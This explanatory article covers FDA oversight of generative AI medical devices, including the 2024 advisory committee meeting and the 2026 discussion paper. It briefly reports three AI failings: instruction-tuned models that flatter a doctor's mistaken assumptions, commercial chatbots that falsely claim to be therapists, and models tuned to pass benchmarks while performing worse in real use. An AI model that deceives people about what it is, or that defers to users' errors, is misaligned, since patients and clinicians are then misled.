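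Califf's comparison between farms and hospitals is weaker than he makes it sound. Farms follow food safety rules partly because the rules are law and an inspector may come. Califf did not name a penalty for a hospital that fails to validate its AI. Farmers' mistakes can also be easier to trace. Contaminated lettuce can give many people the same infection, which investigators can trace to its source. A model that adds a false diagnosis to one note in 2,000 leaves no such pattern.

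Self-regulation also conflicts with what Califf says about money. If hospitals choose AI for its effect on revenue and seldom measure what happens to patients, they have little reason to start paying for that measurement voluntarily, so someone would have to require it. In *Supporting Health AI for Impact*, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health proposes that the federal agency that runs Medicare require hospitals to test and monitor AI locally, while the FDA gains more power to demand data on outcomes. Hospitals depend on Medicare payments, so this requirement would use their financial interest to benefit patients. It would be hardest on small hospitals with thin margins.

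In March 2024, Califf said the FDA was considering a network of assurance laboratories, independent bodies that would test AI tools for developers and hospitals. The laboratories would probably be at major universities or academic health centers and could both validate and monitor AI, according to a 2024 article carried by cur.at. A rural hospital could then rely on a laboratory's results instead of hiring its own data scientists.

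Smaller providers worried about conflicts of interest, according to Sumability's brief news summary, *FDA Seeks More Resources to Oversee AI's Growing Role in Healthcare*. A leading medical center may develop AI itself or work with a large technology company, and its laboratory could then judge a small competitor's product. Testing fees would also burden a start-up more than an established firm. Publishing test methods and barring laboratories from assessing their partners' products would reduce the conflicts of interest.

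The laboratories are also somewhat at odds with Califf's own argument for testing each tool where clinicians use it. A central laboratory could screen out bad products and supply methods for local tests, but by his reasoning it couldn't replace those tests.

### What he asked Congress for

Califf "repeatedly pressed Congress" to empower the FDA to regulate AI in health care, according to Politico, which does not list the powers he wanted. Under his leadership, the FDA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it needed authority to collect performance data to track whether algorithms remain effective, according to the article carried by cur.at. The FDA also wanted to set safeguards for individual algorithms instead of relying on the existing classes of medical device.

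The power to collect data would address drift directly and let the FDA monitor more products without sending staff to test them. As the article describes them, neither request would extend the agency's authority to administrative software or to decision support that is exempt. Even if Congress had granted both, a hospital could still have bought a note-writing tool that the FDA had never reviewed.

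Congress has not acted on the GAO's 2024 recommendation that the FDA set out the legal changes it needs, according to Legis1. Some people in the industry also want change. *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI*, a 2025 Bloomberg Government article on a House hearing that September, reports that Andrew Ibrahim, chief clinical officer of the AI company Viz.ai, said he had sympathy for an agency facing technology it is "not really designed to evaluate right now." Califf told the RAPS conference a year later that regulations "need an update." The FDA had asked the public a month earlier how it should regulate generative AI devices.

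## The November 2024 advisory committee meeting on generative AI

The FDA had put many of the same questions to a panel of outside experts almost two years earlier. It announced the Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) in October 2023, during Califf's second term, to get advice on technologies such as AI, remote monitoring and health apps. The committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 and spent both days on generative AI.

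FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 1 Conference* (2024) lists fifteen panelists. Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired the panel. The others included doctors, a psychologist, a computer scientist and several specialists in medical data, most of them from universities or health systems. Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic represented industry, and Melissa Clarkson of the University of Kentucky represented consumers.

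Bhatt called an advisory committee "the most formal and public way" for the FDA to receive outside advice on science, but the agency doesn't have to follow that advice. The FDA asked the members to discuss questions, not to approve anything, and the minutes record no votes. In its summary, the FDA often wrote that the committee "generally agreed," so it is hard to tell how many members backed a given recommendation.

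Califf opened the meeting by asking for help balancing patients' outcomes against financial return, and for a system to continuously validate AI where clinicians use it. He then left, saying he would watch the rest on YouTube.

### Evidence before approval

The FDA first asked what information it should see before approving a generative device. A manufacturer that builds on another company's foundation model may not know what data that model was trained on. The output is also hard to score. Dale Webster, a health AI research director at Google, told the committee that generated text has no standard measure of correctness, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024).

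Aldo Badano, the FDA laboratory director, compared three ways of testing such output. His example was a device that drafts the radiologist's report from a medical image. The tester has a clinician's report on the same image and must decide whether the draft is good enough.

With a benchmark, the tester runs the device on a standard set of images and scores every draft by a fixed formula. This is quick, and it lets the tester compare several products on the same cases. But a developer can tune a model to the benchmark, so that it scores well there but worse in another hospital. The formula may also miss serious errors. Suppose the clinician wrote "small effusion at the base of the right lung" and the draft has "left" instead of "right." Eight of the nine words match, so a formula that measures similar wording would score the draft highly even though it names the wrong lung.

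Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies AI-written medical reports, made the same complaint about two widely used text metrics. His team has built replacements that compare the anatomical and medical terms in the two reports, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024).

Expert review would catch an error such as the wrong lung in a draft. A radiologist reads the draft and judges whether any error could seriously harm the patient. Badano said this works for many kinds of task, but it takes a lot of expensive expert time, and experts sometimes disagree.

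A tester can also use one model to evaluate another. Badano's laboratory was developing an evaluator that applies a series of yes-or-no questions to a draft and calculates the rate of each type of error. It can check far more reports than a radiologist can. But if the evaluator and the device are too similar, they may miss the same errors. Califf's suggestion that one language model check another has the same weakness. Badano said people must oversee the process. Radiologists could, for instance, review a random sample of the evaluator's answers, which would be much less work than reading every draft.

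The committee wanted manufacturers to report how often a device hallucinates, how serious its errors are, how consistent its answers are and how it performs in different groups of patients, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). It also wanted to know what limits the developer had placed on inputs and outputs, and whether the model was locked. Members accepted that a manufacturer might not be able to get all this from the owner of a foundation model. In that case, they thought the manufacturer's plan for monitoring the device after release would matter more, and they wanted the FDA to see it before approval.

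Speakers disagreed about whether the FDA's existing procedures suit this kind of evidence. Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health questioned whether it is valid to compare a new device with an older one, as the 510(k) procedure requires. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, doubted that equivalence tests were enough for generative AI. He preferred to test each device's own accuracy and then keep checking it in clinical use.

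Apurv Soni, a professor at UMass Chan Medical School, worried that Dreyer's approach would neglect studies of whether patients do better with a tool than without it. Dreyer thought rigid studies of that kind might be inefficient. Soni suggested natural experiments, such as comparing hospitals that adopt a tool early with those that adopt it late. Soni had the stronger argument if the aim is to learn whether patients benefit, because an accurate draft report may still not help them.

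### Relying on human review

The second question was about managing risk. Members pointed out that generative devices, unlike most older ones, are probabilistic, and can seem human, which may lead users to trust them too much. Danielle Bitterman, a guest speaker from Brigham and Women's, added that tuning a model to follow instructions can make it overly compliant. Its answers might then follow a doctor's mistaken assumption instead of correcting it.

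The committee's main safeguard was a trained person who reviews the output. Members called this essential but conceded that training clinicians might not be enough.

Nina Kottler, the radiologist who had warned about new scanners, presented figures on how well radiologists catch errors in AI drafts. She is a senior medical officer at Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice. A panel of experts had examined 3,000 reports in which a generative system drafted the impression, the radiologist's summary of what the image means. About 4.8% of the drafts contained an error that could affect the patient's care. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate was lower, though the FDA's minutes give it as 1% in one place and 0.5% in another.

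This is good evidence that review helps but doesn't catch everything. Kottler's company has a commercial interest, since one of its subsidiaries is now developing a tool that drafts reports. Radiologists are also unusually well placed to find errors because they can look at the image themselves. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, asked about primary care and emergency departments in poorly resourced centers, where AI might work with less supervision. Kottler replied that some errors are acceptable but those that significantly affect patients are not. She did not think generative AI should work on its own in radiology.

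The committee concluded that manufacturers, health systems and clinicians share responsibility. Sonja Fulmer, deputy director of the FDA's digital health center, pointed out that the agency has authority over only the manufacturers. Other bodies would therefore have to hold health systems and clinicians accountable.

### What to tell patients

Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, testified that the FDA should require transparency whenever a product uses generative AI. He wanted explanations that patients could understand and said the tools must not be "black boxes." He also wanted the agency to presume that some generative devices belong in Class III, its highest-risk category, or to create stricter procedures for them. He said companies that concealed harms could face serious legal consequences.

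The committee's advice was milder. It said that it "may be important" for patients to know how a generative device contributed to their care, and suggested labeling the output. Members said the evidence the FDA requires should still depend on the risk of the particular device, and did not recommend presuming that all generative devices are high risk.

Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, argued that patients have a right to see AI output that informs their care, as part of their medical records. She also wanted a formal way for them to report errors. Her proposal would do more than a label to correct an invented diagnosis of diabetes, because a patient who knows that AI helped write her note still has to read it to find the error.

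Disclosure can come from health systems and state law as well as from the FDA. Christopher Longhurst told the committee that UC San Diego Health tells patients when AI helped draft a message to them. The practice inspired a California law that requires such disclosure in health care communications.

### Monitoring in use

The second day was mostly about what happens after devices are released. Webster explained that software can efficiently check the output of a predictive tool, such as the category it assigns to an image. Checking generated text requires human judgment, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and costly. The FDA also asked about devices that send queries to consumer AI services, which are not medical devices themselves.

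The committee recommended automated audits that would compare each hospital's data with the model's training data to detect drift. It wanted monitoring to cover hallucinations, the harm they cause and patients' long-term outcomes. Members also discussed a limited release before a device goes on general sale, and registries that would send results back to community hospitals.

One inexpensive measure is how often clinicians correct the output. The American College of Radiology was already collecting data on AI tools from 15 pilot sites so that each site could compare its results with national figures. Bernardo Bizzo, who presented the program, suggested that when AI drafts a report, the program should track clinically meaningful changes between the draft and the final version. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics on the committee, cautioned that one clinician's correction is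 not always right. He thought a robust evaluation might need several experts or information about what later happened to the patient.

Counting corrections can also make a tool seem to improve when radiologists have become careless. Suppose a tool makes 48 serious errors in 1,000 drafts and radiologists correct 43 of them. If they later correct only 20, the hospital's count of errors falls by more than half, although the tool is no better and more false statements are reaching patients' records.

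Speakers also disagreed about how much to ask of hospitals. Dreyer wanted each site to validate and monitor its own tools, and suggested that the FDA consider formal responsibilities for those who deploy them. Maddox warned that heavy requirements could create a "digital divide," because small and rural hospitals lack the data systems to comply and might have to do without AI. Elkin hoped that regional health record exchanges and federal data projects would take over some of the work. The exchanges might also help hospitals track patients who went elsewhere.

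### How far the committee answered Califf

The committee gave Califf many of the components of a validation system. A hospital could start with a limited release, audit the output automatically, have experts review a sample and send the results to a registry. The radiology pilot shows that some of this is practical. But the committee didn't settle who would run the system outside radiology or who would pay for it. It also didn't resolve Maddox's objection, which matters a great deal if Califf is right that even large health systems can't yet validate their AI.

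Califf's request about money got almost no answer. In the closest exchange in the minutes, Soni asked how to measure efficiency, and Dreyer replied that this was the market's responsibility, not the FDA's. But Califf had complained that the market already rewards AI for its effect on revenue, so leaving the matter to the market would not address his concern. The FDA is partly to blame, because none of its three questions mentioned finances. The committee did call for long-term monitoring of patients' outcomes, which would at least give hospitals something to weigh against revenue.

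### What the FDA did next

In January 2025, shortly before Califf left office, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for all AI-enabled devices. The agency asked them to describe the model and its data, test it in relevant groups of patients and, where appropriate, plan how to monitor it in use. It suggested a model card, a short standard description of a model, as one way to present some of this information. The committee had also suggested model cards, although the FDA had probably written much of the draft before the meeting. The agency did not set separate rules for generative AI, but it asked the public whether its recommendations adequately covered the technology.

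According to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked on 30 September 2025 for practical advice on measuring how AI devices, including generative ones, perform in real use. Califf had made a similar request to the committee.

The committee met again that November to discuss digital mental health devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that experts were worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

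On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) and is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by how far it directs or takes action, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that gives general information about a minor complaint would rank low, while one that changed a patient's drug dose by itself would rank high.

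The paper's most novel idea is to assess these devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, which Axios describes in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and remain subject to public reporting, but nobody tests them on every possible patient. Similarly, a device would undergo benchmark tests before approval and monitoring afterward.

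Rajpurkar had told the committee in 2024 about a weakness in this comparison, the gap between a language model's results on medical exams and its performance with real patients. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision, but a model can pass the exams without that experience. The FDA's approach therefore depends heavily on the stages after the exam.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for robust monitoring afterward, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics, a consultancy for device companies, had proposed a similar trade at the 2024 meeting. It would bring useful products to patients sooner, and it fits Califf's view that tests before release can't establish how a tool will perform. But the FDA would give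 up evidence it can demand now and rely instead on monitoring that Califf says hospitals aren't equipped to do. The trade is safe only if someone shows, before the device is widely used, that the monitoring works.

The FDA suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission, but would still have to evaluate its own finished product. This would partly address the committee's concern about missing information, though developers could decline to share anything.

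Covington notes that the paper doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices. The FDA says on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is not meant to address whether the agency would need new legal authority. Formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

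### Who should be responsible

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device companies by early November 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

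Califf had concluded the opposite, that health systems should do the validating. Providers have an obvious interest in avoiding the cost and the liability, but they are right that a hospital can't inspect a model it doesn't own or test an update it hasn't heard about. A developer, though, usually doesn't know what happened to the patients. The FDA could require the developer to pay for monitoring and act on the results, but hospitals would still have to supply the records.

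Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should provide products that continue to work well, which is "not always happening," and that health care institutions should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### Still no authorized device

The FDA has not yet authorized a medical device that uses generative AI, including large language models. An FDA official said at the 2024 meeting that none of the 950 AI devices then authorized used generative AI. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August 2026 paper that this was still true.

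Some recent products come close. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared a tool built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, so it produces the same kind of output as older tools.

Several companies are developing devices that draft radiology reports, the example Badano gave. In late November 2026 Harrison.ai said its device had received breakthrough status, which RecovryAI's patient app also has. According to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), showing radiologists a draft cut their reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. The device is for investigational use only, and the company says 16% of products with breakthrough status have gained authorization.

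The FDA is testing a version of the tradeoff between early evidence and later monitoring in a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts selected companies from premarket authorization requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.
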